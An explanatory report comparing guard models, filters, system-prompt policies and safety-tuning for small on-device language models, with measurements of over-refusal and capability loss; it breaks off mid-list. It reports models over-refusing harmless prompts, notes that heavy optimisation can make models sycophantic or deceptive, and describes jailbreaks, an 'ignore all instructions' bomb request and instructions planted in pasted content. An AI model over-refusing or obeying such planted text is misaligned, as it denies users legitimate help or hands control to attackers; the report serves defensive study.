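# Guard models and system-level safeguards as an alternative to safety-tuning on-device language models

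## Three places to put safety: the weights, the prompt and the system around the model

A small language model is a neural network that generates text and can run on a phone or laptop, without a server. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. A small model usually has 1 to 4 billion of them. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, puts the model in the company's operating systems at around 3 billion, compared with hundreds of billions for a large model on a server. Apps use small models to summarise messages, redraft emails and answer simple questions.

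The same model can also write abuse or encourage self-harm in response to some prompts. A developer can try to prevent this in three places. They can train the generator (the model that writes the answer), changing its weights so that it declines harmful requests by itself. They can instruct it how to behave through a system prompt, which is fixed text placed before the user's text on every request. Or they can add software around the generator that inspects its inputs and outputs and can stop the exchange.

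### One request, start to finish

Apple's talk gives the example of a diary app. The developer has written instructions for the generator to help people keep a diary by asking about their day, and a user types that today was rough.

Apple's engineers recommend putting safety wording in the system prompt, because Apple trained its model to obey the developer's instructions over the user's text. In the diary app, they add a sentence asking for empathetic, wholesome replies to negative messages. A developer can change that sentence in a minute without changing the weights. The engineers concede that such wording is "not bulletproof", and its effect also depends on how well the model was trained to follow instructions.

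The next safeguard is the input check, which can be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a mixture. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) combines pattern lists and a small classifier around a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A request that matches a list of known harmless patterns passes immediately. Any other request is blocked if it matches a known harmful pattern or if the classifier flags it as a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round safeguards. The rest pass. An intermediate step then sorts the admitted requests by intent, so that a message suggesting self-harm can reach the generator with an extra instruction attached instead of being blocked. The lists and settings are in configuration files, and the developer can revise them, or swap in a different generator, without retraining anything.

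Stopping a request early also saves time. In the log that Zhou and colleagues published, the system took 0 milliseconds to reject a demand to ignore all instructions and explain bomb-making, and 917 milliseconds to handle a question about the capital of France, which went through the whole path. But the system needs to enforce its rejections. When the researchers had it only record them, the share of harmful requests it intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%.

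The generator then writes its answer. This is the only step where a lasting change of behaviour requires training. Adapters, small sets of added weights that specialise a shared base model for one task, are a partial exception because they have to be trained but leave the base model unchanged. Microsoft's *Phi Silica platform card* describes a small model that ships with Windows and allows developers to load their own adapters.

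The output check inspects the finished answer, often together with the request. Apple has one because a user may craft a prompt that gets past the input check. Many apps display text as the generator produces it, so their check has to run repeatedly on unfinished text, which Microsoft says adds a modest overhead. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier for this situation that can intervene mid-answer, again without retraining the generator.

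Developers can set how strict the two checks are. Microsoft's *Content moderation* page shows a few lines of code that set a maximum severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, separately for the prompt and the response. The strict "low" setting returns only content rated 0 or 1. Microsoft still blocks the content it rates as highest-risk, whatever settings the developer chooses.

In the last step, an answer that passes the checks goes to the user unchanged. If a check fails, the app receives an error, and its developer decides what the user sees. The *GenAiException.ErrorCode* page in Google's Android documentation lists separate codes for requests and responses that fail a policy check. If the response error arrives while text is already appearing, Google suggests removing that text from the screen. Apple says the app should explain the block or offer an alternative if the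 user is waiting, but can drop the result silently if the feature ran unprompted.

### Safety-tuning and guard models

Safety-tuning trains the generator to refuse harmful requests or handle them with care by changing its weights. It usually has two stages. In the supervised stage, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with the answer they want, and adjust the weights until the generator tends to produce similar answers. In preference training, people or another model compare answers to the same request, and the training shifts the weights towards the preferred ones. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates it an effective way to teach beneficial behaviour, but warns that too much optimisation for human approval can make a model sycophantic or deceptive. Because the learned behaviour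 is spread through the weights, there is no separate part to edit, and a developer who wants a different policy generally has to train the model again.

A lightly tuned generator has learned to follow instructions but has had little or no safety-tuning.

A guard model is a separate classifier that takes a prompt, or a prompt and its answer, and labels it as allowed or disallowed under some policy, often with the category of harm. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* that a guard can itself be a language model but need not share the generator's architecture or weights. A developer can therefore replace one and keep the other.

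Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, write the combination as a formula. Let x be the request, y the generator's answer, and s the guard's verdict, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The probability that the user receives a response r is

p(r | x, y) = p(s = 1 | x, y) · I(r = y) + p(s = 0 | x, y) · I(r = refusal)

where I(…) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In words, the user gets either the generator's answer, unaltered, or a stock refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot help with this matter." There is nothing in between. For every answer the guard passes, then, the generator's full ability reaches the user, which is the main attraction of the approach. The same holds for a harmful answer that the guard passes by mistake. It arrives complete.

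### Counting hits and false alarms

Four measures describe how well such a check works, and all of them come from the same small table. Zhou and colleagues ran the input and output checks of their system on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Blocked | Not blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 176 | 24 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 21 | 179 | 200 |

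- Recall is the share of harmful items that the check flags: 176 of 200, or 88%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: 21 of 200, or 10.5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 176 of 197, or 89.3%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.887 here on a scale from 0 to 1.

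F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A check that blocked all 400 prompts would have perfect recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 0.667. Precision and F1 also depend on the share of prompts that are harmful, while recall and the false positive rate do not. Half the prompts in this test were harmful, surely far more than an ordinary phone user sends, so the 89.3% would not carry over to a real app.

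Most guards produce a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which content is blocked. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 24 missed prompts but add to the 21 false alarms. Changing the threshold doesn't help with kinds of harm the guard never learned to recognise. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) says that external classifiers in general are modular and easy to update, but that a fixed list of categories and a finite set of labelled examples limit what they can detect, especially where harm is subtle or the language is not English.

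The 21 false alarms are over-blocking, in which a safeguard outside the generator stops a harmless request. Over-refusal is when the generator itself declines one. Zhou and colleagues also measured over-refusal by running the Qwen model without the checks. It refused 138 of the harmful prompts and 3 of the harmless ones. The checks stopped 38 more harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did, and 18 more harmless ones. The 138 refusals also show that the model had already been trained to refuse, so the full system had two kinds of protection.

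### What a phone or laptop imposes

Memory is the tightest limit. Fedorov and colleagues call it the main bottleneck on many mobile devices, where the operating system may slow a program that claims a large block of memory. On laptops, Windows may unload Phi Silica when memory runs short, and the next request has to wait for it to reload.

A guard model is a second model that has to share the device's memory. Alfarra and colleagues, who work at Qualcomm, paired a Llama generator of 1 billion parameters with a guard of similar size. Memory use doubled, and the computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) rose from 2.1 to 4.6 billion operations. A guard that waits for the complete answer also delays the first word the user sees. The share of answers judged safe on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, rose from 71% to 99%. The judge was a larger guard from the same family as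 the one being tested, which may have inflated the result, but the gain is large. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), current guards have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and take on the order of seconds to run on an ordinary processor.

Battery life also matters. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* says that Android limits how much each app may use the built-in model, with a separate quota for battery use, and serves only the app in the foreground. It also says that features work without a reliable internet connection. An assistant that has to work offline needs its safeguards on the device too, because it cannot send a doubtful request to a bigger classifier on a server. New rules reach it only when it next connects.

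The last constraint is that the vendor does not monitor how people use the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check conversations for signs of misuse and close the accounts of people who persist, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the standard safeguards. On-device systems are designed without it. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) explains that AICore, the Android service that runs Google's small model, keeps no record of inputs or outputs. Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note* likewise states that the device sends no prompts or outputs to Microsoft during use. This improves privacy, but it also means that someone can try a hundred phrasings of a forbidden request without the vendor noticing, so the safeguards have to hold on each attempt. Much of the responsibility moves to app developers,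 whom Google makes solely responsible for the safety of their users' experience.

### The pure design and the layered design

In the pure design, the generator is lightly tuned and all policy enforcement sits outside its weights, in guard models, word filters, the system prompt and operating-system controls. In the layered design, the generator is safety-tuned and guards are added on top. The large vendors' published descriptions show the layered design. When Apple presented its third generation of models in 2026, it listed both alignment in post-training and guardrail models for particular languages. Zhang and Couque describe safety training for Gemini Nano and filters on its input and output. Microsoft's *Phi Silica, small but mighty on-device SLM* (2024) reports that the model behind Phi Silica went through safety alignment and that local content moderation is also available.

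The case for layers is that they fail in different places. Apple's engineers compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where something falls through only if the holes line up. Suppose the generator answers a share h of harmful requests with harmful text, and the guard misses a share m of those answers. Harmful text then reaches the user for a share h × m of harmful requests. Safety-tuning lowers h, and a better guard lowers m. With invented numbers, if h is 0.2 and m is 0.1, 2% of harmful requests succeed. If h is 0.9 without safety-tuning, 9% succeed with the same guard. In practice, safety-tuning may also change m, because the harmful answers that remain could be harder or easier for the guard to classify.

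So a developer who chooses the pure design is relying almost entirely on m staying low, while users may be trying to raise it. Microsoft tells developers that its filters "mitigate but do not eliminate" the risk of jailbreaks, even though those filters have a safety-tuned model behind them. Whether the pure design is reasonable depends on how much ability a small generator keeps without safety-tuning, how much easier its policy is to change, and how much more harm gets through.

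## What safety-tuning costs a small generator

The pure design preserves only the ability that safety-tuning would have removed. If a safety-tuned generator does its other work as well as a lightly tuned one, there must be another reason to rely on a guard. In 2026 experiments on generators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, safety-tuning lowered average scores on reasoning tests by 0 to about 5 percentage points. The best recipes lowered them by less than 1 point, and some models improved.

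Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, or the safety tax when safety-tuning causes it, a name that comes from *Safety Tax* (2025). Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

tax = max(0, J(before) − J(after))

where J is the model's average score on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. A model that improves pays a tax of zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the loss as inevitable, but several of the measurements below show none.

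### Why teaching refusal could damage other skills

One explanation is that a small network has fewer weights to store what it has learned, so new behaviour is more likely to displace old. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) cite earlier findings that larger models forget less during further training, and expect that this explains why their own large models kept their skills.

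Limited capacity can't be the only cause of the loss, though. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of safety examples. Its reasoning score fell by 0.5 points when it had written the examples itself and by 22.6 points when a DeepSeek model of similar size had written them.

A second explanation fits that result better. Training moves the weights in small steps, and a step that improves refusals may undo part of what the model learned about mathematics. Let g_s be the direction of change that safety training asks for, g_r the direction that would improve reasoning, and η the size of the step. Sun and colleagues show that the reasoning performance lost in one step is approximately

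−η ⟨g_s, g_r⟩

where ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is positive if the two directions broadly agree and negative if they conflict. The loss therefore depends on the training examples as well as on the model. Nor is it peculiar to safety. According to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), publicly released fine-tunes of small Llama and Qwen models, made for many different purposes, scored on average about 9 points lower on general capability than the models they started from.

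Refusals can also spread to harmless requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that a model learns to associate refusal with all the wording of the harmful examples, including the harmless parts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example of a model that learned to refuse a question about blowing up a house and also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. In one experiment, they tied the stock refusal sentence to one keyword at a time. When the keyword was "steal", a Mistral model answered 40% of harmless questions of that type, compared with 68% when its training contained no stock refusals.

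The model that refuses to explain how to inflate a balloon still has the knowledge to answer. A guard that replaces the generator's refusals takes on the risk of over-blocking, but the generator keeps any skill that safety-tuning would have removed.

### The early finding that small models pay more

The idea that small models suffer most goes back to two sets of experiments at the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) tested seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They either placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each task or trained the model to behave as though those conversations were there. Neither method trained refusals. On two programming tests, the added text lowered the smaller models' scores but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.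 On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, they found a small loss, which *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes as unrelated to size. So the first evidence that alignment hurts small models came largely from prompting, which the pure design also uses.

Bai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make models of various sizes both helpful and harmless. They compared the models' average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge and language before and after this training. The small models became less accurate, a loss the researchers called "severe 'alignment taxes'". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompts had no worked examples and scored about the same as before when they did. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* puts the boundary between loss and gain at roughly 10 billion parameters, well above the size of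 any model that runs comfortably on a phone.

Because the training taught helpfulness and harmlessness together, these results don't isolate the effect of refusals. A lightly tuned generator still has to learn to be helpful, so some of the loss would remain in the pure design. Small models have also improved greatly since 2022.

### Losses in current small models

The most useful recent data come from Lee and colleagues, who applied six safety-tuning recipes to small reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. DirectRefusal simply trains the model to refuse harmful requests immediately after a fixed line of thought, and SafePath trains it only to begin its reasoning with a safety reminder. SafeChain and STAR-1 use training examples written by a much larger model. SafeKey uses the STAR-1 examples and adds a component that strengthens safety signals inside the network.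 In ThinkSafe, the researchers' own recipe, the small model writes its own training examples.

The table shows the change in points, averaged over four tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH500 and AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), and GPQA (graduate-level science). R1-Distill is a small model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its large R1 model.

| | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
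|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before tuning | 45.0 | 53.8 | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| DirectRefusal | −4.3 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| SafeChain | −5.1 | −0.2 | −3.9 | −0.5 |
| STAR-1 | −3.3 | −1.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| SafePath | −0.7 | +0.9 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| SafeKey | −2.9 | −1.9 | −2.2 | +1.4 |
| ThinkSafe | −1.0 | +3.5 | −0.5 | +2.7 |

Within the Qwen family, the old pattern of smaller models faring worse seems to hold. Across the six recipes, the smallest model lost an average of 2.9 points and the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 1.3, while the 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.8 and an 8-billion-parameter version gained 2.5. The DeepSeek models show the reverse, with an average change of about zero at 1.5 billion parameters and a loss of almost 3 points at 8 billion.

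Sun and colleagues applied seven safety-tuning recipes to the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and tested it on mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions. The changes in score ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 1.5. Their larger models often lost more. Alpha-Align lowered scores by 2.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 5.6 at 7 billion and 9.0 at 14 billion, and STAR-1 lowered them by 2.5, 4.0 and 4.7. Perhaps the larger models lost more because they started from much higher scores. Either way, it no longer seems safe to assume that a model will lose many points because it is small.

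Differences of a point or two deserve little weight. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the five-test average in Sun and colleagues' results by 0.67 points. Some of the gains also look suspicious. All six recipes raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's GPQA score from 50.7% to between 57.8% and 61.2%. Safety examples are very unlikely to have taught the model graduate-level science, so the tuning probably changed how it presented its answers.

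A small drop in a model's score can also mean that the tuning did very little. SafePath lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by only 0.7 points, but the share of HarmBench requests that the model answered harmfully fell only from 68.4% to 67.6%. SafeChain lowered the same model's score by 5.1 points and raised its share of harmful answers on StrongReject, another collection of harmful requests, from 66% to 73%.

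These experiments are an imperfect guide to the pure design for two more reasons. The starting models had already had some safety training, so the results measure the capability lost to further training but exclude any lost to the original developers' tuning. The tests also mostly cover mathematics and science, whereas a phone's built-in model is mainly used for summaries and emails.

### Over-refusal

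Lee and colleagues measured over-refusal separately, using harmless prompts from the XSTest benchmark that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process. The figures are the percentage of these prompts that each model refused.

| | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
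| DirectRefusal | 83.6 | 8.4 | 61.6 | 32.0 |
| SafeChain | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| STAR-1 | 22.4 | 1.2 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| SafePath | 4.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| SafeKey | 18.4 | 3.6 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 6.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The choice of recipe affects refusals of harmless prompts far more than it affects reasoning. DirectRefusal made the smallest model nearly useless for these prompts, while ThinkSafe raised its refusal rate by about 1 point. The two effects need to be reported separately, because DirectRefusal took less than 1 point from the 1.7-billion-parameter model's reasoning score, yet the model refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts.

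Kim and Kim come closest to showing what happens when a developer adds refusals to a model that has none. They started with raw versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned only to continue text, and trained each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. When the training answers to the harmful requests contained a stock refusal followed by an explanation, the models answered only 49% and 48% of harmless but alarming prompts. When the researchers deleted the stock refusal and kept the explanation, both models answered 69%. However, compliance with harmful requests rose slightly on one of the two tests, from 5% to 10% for Gemma and from 2% to 7% for Qwen.

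Model size made little difference. Llama and Qwen models with about 70 billion parameters answered 52% and 49% of the harmless prompts when their training included the stock sentence, and 71% and 76% when it didn't. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), the largest Llama, also with 70 billion parameters, was the model most prone to over-refusal.

Training on more bare refusals makes a model answer fewer harmless prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama that Kim and Kim trained this way answered 46% of the harmless prompts after 256 examples and 18% after 2,048. When the refusals included explanations, the figure stayed at about 65%. Developers' released chat versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better, answering 74% to 90% of the same prompts, although Mistral's version also complied with most of the harmful ones.

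Over-refusal rates are hard to compare across papers. Lee and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model tuned with STAR-1 refused 2.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, while Sun and colleagues report 30% for STAR-1 on what appears to be the same model. The two teams probably trained the model differently and may also have judged refusals differently, so comparisons within one paper are much safer.

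### How developers can lower the cost

The oldest remedy is to keep training the model on other material during safety-tuning. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, by mixing in ordinary pretraining text, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports that this greatly reduced the loss of other skills. Sun and colleagues mix in mathematics, programming and general questions. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model without this material, it scored 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test and 3.6 points lower on a programming test, and was not clearly safer.

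They also correct the conflict between updates directly. At each step the training software checks whether the safety direction opposes the reasoning direction. If it does, the software replaces g_s with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

This removes the part of the safety update that points against reasoning and leaves the rest unchanged. To a first approximation, the step then cannot harm reasoning, though small errors can build up over many steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the full method ended 1.5 points above its starting score.

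Choosing training examples that resemble the model's own writing helps too. ThinkSafe puts an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt, records the model's reply, discards replies that a guard model rates unsafe, and trains the model on the rest and on its answers to harmless prompts. The model can predict such text easily. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 1.55 on these examples and 7.35 on those from STAR-1.

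Safety-tuning need not lower even the smallest Qwen model's score. ThinkSafe added a training term that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to its original ones, and the model scored 45.5, half a point higher than before. The whole process took under three and a half hours on two data-centre processors, so expense is hardly a reason for a phone maker to skip it.

Another option is to train only an adapter, most commonly LoRA. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that this makes reasoning models safe without compromising their reasoning. That conclusion looks too strong for very small models. Lee and colleagues used LoRA in all their main experiments, including the one in which SafeChain lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by 5.1 points. An adapter limits how much training can change a model, but badly matched examples can still do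 damage.

Training a model to answer harmless requests that look harmful can reduce over-refusal. *FalseReject* (2025) provides a collection of these requests and reports minimal loss of general language ability. When Sun and colleagues added examples from it to the training data for their 7-billion-parameter model, average over-refusal on three tests fell from 47.7% to 22.3%, still well above the untuned model's 4.7%. The safety score fell from 99.0 to 96.1.

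### The same small model, tuned or guarded

No published study seems to have compared a safety-tuned copy of a small base model with a guarded copy of the same model on the same capability tests. That experiment would settle how much capability a small model loses to safety-tuning.

The closest study, by Alfarra and colleagues, compared small generators alone, with a guard, and with trained "soft prompts", which are 100 strings of numbers placed before the user's text. Training adjusts these numbers, but not the generator's weights, until the generator imitates the combination of generator and guard. The researchers measured safety for all three versions, but their main tests of usefulness, run on a phone, left out the version with a guard.

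Those tests used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. One method of training the soft prompts lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 1.2 points and its score on GSM8K by 7.4. Another method lowered the same scores by 3.5 and 4.0 points. The researchers call the loss minimal, which is reasonable for the 1.2-point drop but understates the 7.4-point drop.

The missing score for the guarded version can be estimated. A guard lowers a test score only by blocking correct answers. If it wrongly blocks a share f of them, the score becomes

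guarded score = original score × (1 − f)

The Llama model scored 52.5% on GSM8K by itself and 48.5% with the second type of soft prompt. A guard would have to block 7.6% of the correct answers, about one in thirteen, to lower the score as much. A guard is very unlikely to block that much school arithmetic, so the guarded model would almost certainly score higher on this test. The margin is much smaller with better tuning. ThinkSafe lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score only from 64.9 to 64.4, and a guard that blocked 0.7% of correct answers would remove the guarded model's advantage. Guards will rarely block mathematics questions, but they could easily block questions about medicines or violent news.

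Memory matters more to this choice than any of these percentages. A guard with 1 billion parameters and a generator with 0.6 billion together take up about as much memory as a single generator with 1.7 billion. Leaving the smaller Qwen model untuned preserves at most 5 points in the experiments above. Using the guard's memory for the larger model instead, and safety-tuning it with ThinkSafe, raises the reasoning score from 45.0 to 64.4. For a developer who has to supply both models, a full-sized guard therefore takes a lot of memory to avoid a small loss. The comparison is less one-sided if the guard is much smaller, or if the operating system already keeps one in memory for every app to share.

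## Safety instructions in the system prompt

A developer who can't spare the memory for a guard model can still write a short safety policy in the system prompt. The policy works only if the generator follows instructions well and prioritizes the developer's instructions over the user's. Small models often do one or both poorly.

### What the model receives

A generator receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one sequence of tokens. Software joins the two and inserts special markers to show where each part begins. In Apple's diary app, the sequence would be a marker for the developer's section, the instructions about diaries and empathetic replies, a marker for the user's turn, the remark about a rough day, and a marker for the generator's turn. The generator then writes its reply after the last marker.

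Without a policy, the model draws its answer y to a request x from the distribution p_θ(y | x), where θ stands for the weights. With a policy, it draws from

p_θ(y | policy, x)

A safety policy in the system prompt adds input but leaves the weights θ unchanged, so deleting it restores the original model, with the same abilities and faults.

### What 150 tokens cost

Suppose the policy is 150 tokens long, or roughly 110 English words, and the model has a context window of 4,096 tokens, including its own answer. The policy takes up 3.7% of the window and leaves 3,946 tokens for everything else. It takes up this space only once per conversation, no matter how many turns there are.

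The model also has to process the policy before it can begin to answer. A 150-token policy adds 5% to the input for a 3,000-token document, but it quadruples the input for a 50-token text message. At the 2.1 billion operations per token that Alfarra and colleagues measured for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, processing the policy takes about 315 billion operations. Phones process input faster than they generate output because they can process many input tokens together. Since the policy never changes, software can also save the model's internal state after processing it once and start from that state next time. The saved state takes some memory, but far less than a second model.

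### Competition with the user's text

Small models have trouble following even simple instructions. When Alfarra and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter Llama on a phone, it followed 68.9% of the individual instructions in IFEval, but it followed all the instructions in only 58.4% of prompts. A safety policy usually contains several instructions, and the model has to apply them to requests the policy's writer never saw.

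The user may also ask for the opposite. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to answer in JSON (a data format) and to answer in plain prose. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and counted how often the system prompt won. Then they put both in the user's message and counted again. The difference between the two rates is the extra authority that the system prompt carries:

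authority = rate with separate sections − rate with both in the user's message

It was +0.45 for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, +0.19 for the one with about 4 billion effective parameters, and −0.03 for the one with about 2 billion. The smallest model therefore gave the developer's section no extra weight, although it followed at least 94% of the same instructions when nothing contradicted them.

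Size is only part of the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in 10% of conflicts, and in 2% or less when the user's message was worded like a jailbreak. Its authority score was −0.29, meaning that moving an instruction into the system prompt made the model less likely to obey it. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored +0.02, probably because its input format has no separate section for the developer and puts the system prompt into the user's turn. All these instructions concerned format and style. Safety rules may fare better in a safety-tuned model, which is already trained to refuse harmful requests, but a lightly tuned generator has little besides the system prompt to make it refuse.

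An email or web page that a user pastes in to be summarised can also contain instructions that compete with the policy, and the model reads both in the same sequence. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested 32 model configurations with instructions planted in lower-priority content, such as a tool's output. The models fully adopted the planted instructions in 32% of cases.

A developer can't fix this by writing that the system prompt takes priority. *IHEval* (2025) tested such a statement and found no noticeable improvement. In *Control Illusion* (2025), six models followed single instructions 75% to 91% of the time but did not reliably favour the system prompt when instructions conflicted. The priority has to come from training, as it does in Apple's model, so even the pure design needs some relevant training in the generator's weights for its system prompt to have much effect.

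### Early safety prompts and the shift towards refusal

The best-known early example is the default system prompt that Meta published with Llama 2 in 2023. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) reproduces the prompt, which is about 80 words long and instructs the model to give helpful and honest answers without "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". The French company Mistral offered its own safety prompt, which developers could choose to add.

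In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested both on eight models with 7 billion parameters. They wrote 100 pairs of questions, one harmful and one harmless, that shared a verb, such as how to capture a person and how to capture precious moments with a camera. They sampled 20 answers to each question. The table shows the results for five of the models with Llama 2's prompt, as percentages of the questions.

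| | Harmful, answered: no prompt | Harmful, answered: with prompt | Harmless, refused: no prompt | Harmless, refused: with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Orca 2 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Instruct 0.1 | 65 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67 | 12 | 0 | 2 |

Llama 2 Chat, which had extensive safety-tuning, was no safer with its own default system prompt and refused five times as many harmless questions. Orca 2 and OpenChat, which probably had much less safety-tuning, became much safer with only a small increase in refusals of harmless questions. This is encouraging for replacing safety-tuning with system-level safeguards, though the harmful questions were not written to get around the policy. The prompt's wording also mattered. Mistral Instruct 0.1 answered 31% of the harmful questions with Mistral's own prompt and 55% with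 a shortened version of Llama 2's.

Zheng and colleagues then looked at the models' internal activity. Harmful and harmless questions produced clearly different patterns even without a safety prompt, and adding one did not separate them noticeably further. Instead, it shifted the patterns for both kinds of question in a direction that the researchers had linked to refusal. The models could apparently already tell the questions apart, and the prompt made them more likely to act on the difference.

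A larger experiment from November 2026 points the same way. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, ran 13 models with 72 system prompts and analysed the refusals with two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

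d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more of everything.

The prompts mostly changed c. It averaged 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing, and it was lower with the latter for all 13 models. Spelling out the rules and adding a default for doubtful cases lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363 but barely changed d′, which rose from 2.36 to 2.41.

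The smallest model in the experiment, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, had a d′ of 2.11. With that d′ and the average values of c, a model would refuse 69% of unsafe and 5.4% of safe requests under the answering prompts, and 77% and 8.7% under the refusing prompts. A safety prompt therefore works much like a guard's threshold, except that the developer adjusts it by rewriting sentences. The exact figures are uncertain because another language model labelled the answers, and a person who checked 105 of them agreed with the label on only 69%.

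The XSTest results in *PsychoSafe* (2026) for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters show the same pattern. A safety prompt raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5% (39 more out of 200) and refusals of safe requests from 13.2% to 24.0% (27 more out of 250). d′ rose only from about 1.3 to 1.5, while c fell from 0.44 to −0.04.

### Measurements on small models

Without a safety prompt, models of similar size differ widely in how often they give harmful answers. *SafeTune* (d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 137 harmful requests with no system prompt and collected three answers to each. The share of harmful answers was 46.7% for Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, 29.2% for Gemma 3 with 1 billion, 5.6% for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 2.9% for DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion. The researchers counted an answer as harmful only if it was also relevant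 and useful, so a model could score well by giving poor answers. But the two safest models often gave a stock refusal, which suggests that training accounts for much of the difference.

The researchers then tried to improve the Qwen model by using software to search through combinations of sampling settings and three one-line system prompts, the shortest of which was "You are a safe assistant." Harmful answers became significantly rarer. In one case, the original model declined to help build a fake banking site but then outlined how to build a website anyway, while the adjusted model steered the user elsewhere. However, the search covered only two requests, and the setting that controls repetition had more influence than any other, including the choice of prompt. The experiment can't show what the one-line prompts achieved alone.

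The clearest comparison at this size is with the trained soft prompts of Alfarra and colleagues, which sit where a written policy would. On Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), 100 trained vectors improved the HarmBench safety score by about 20%, with less than 10% more computation and 1% more memory. On a collection of jailbreaks, the gain for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters was a little over 5%. So a prompt can make a small model safer, at least if it has been trained to do so. But developers can't read or edit a trained prompt, so it lacks much of the convenience of written instructions.

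For written safety prompts, published before-and-after figures mostly begin at around 8 billion parameters, and they vary enormously:

- The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for cybersecurity work that passed 54.25% of HarmBench tests without a system prompt and 93% with one. Adding a guard model raised the figure to 98.25%.
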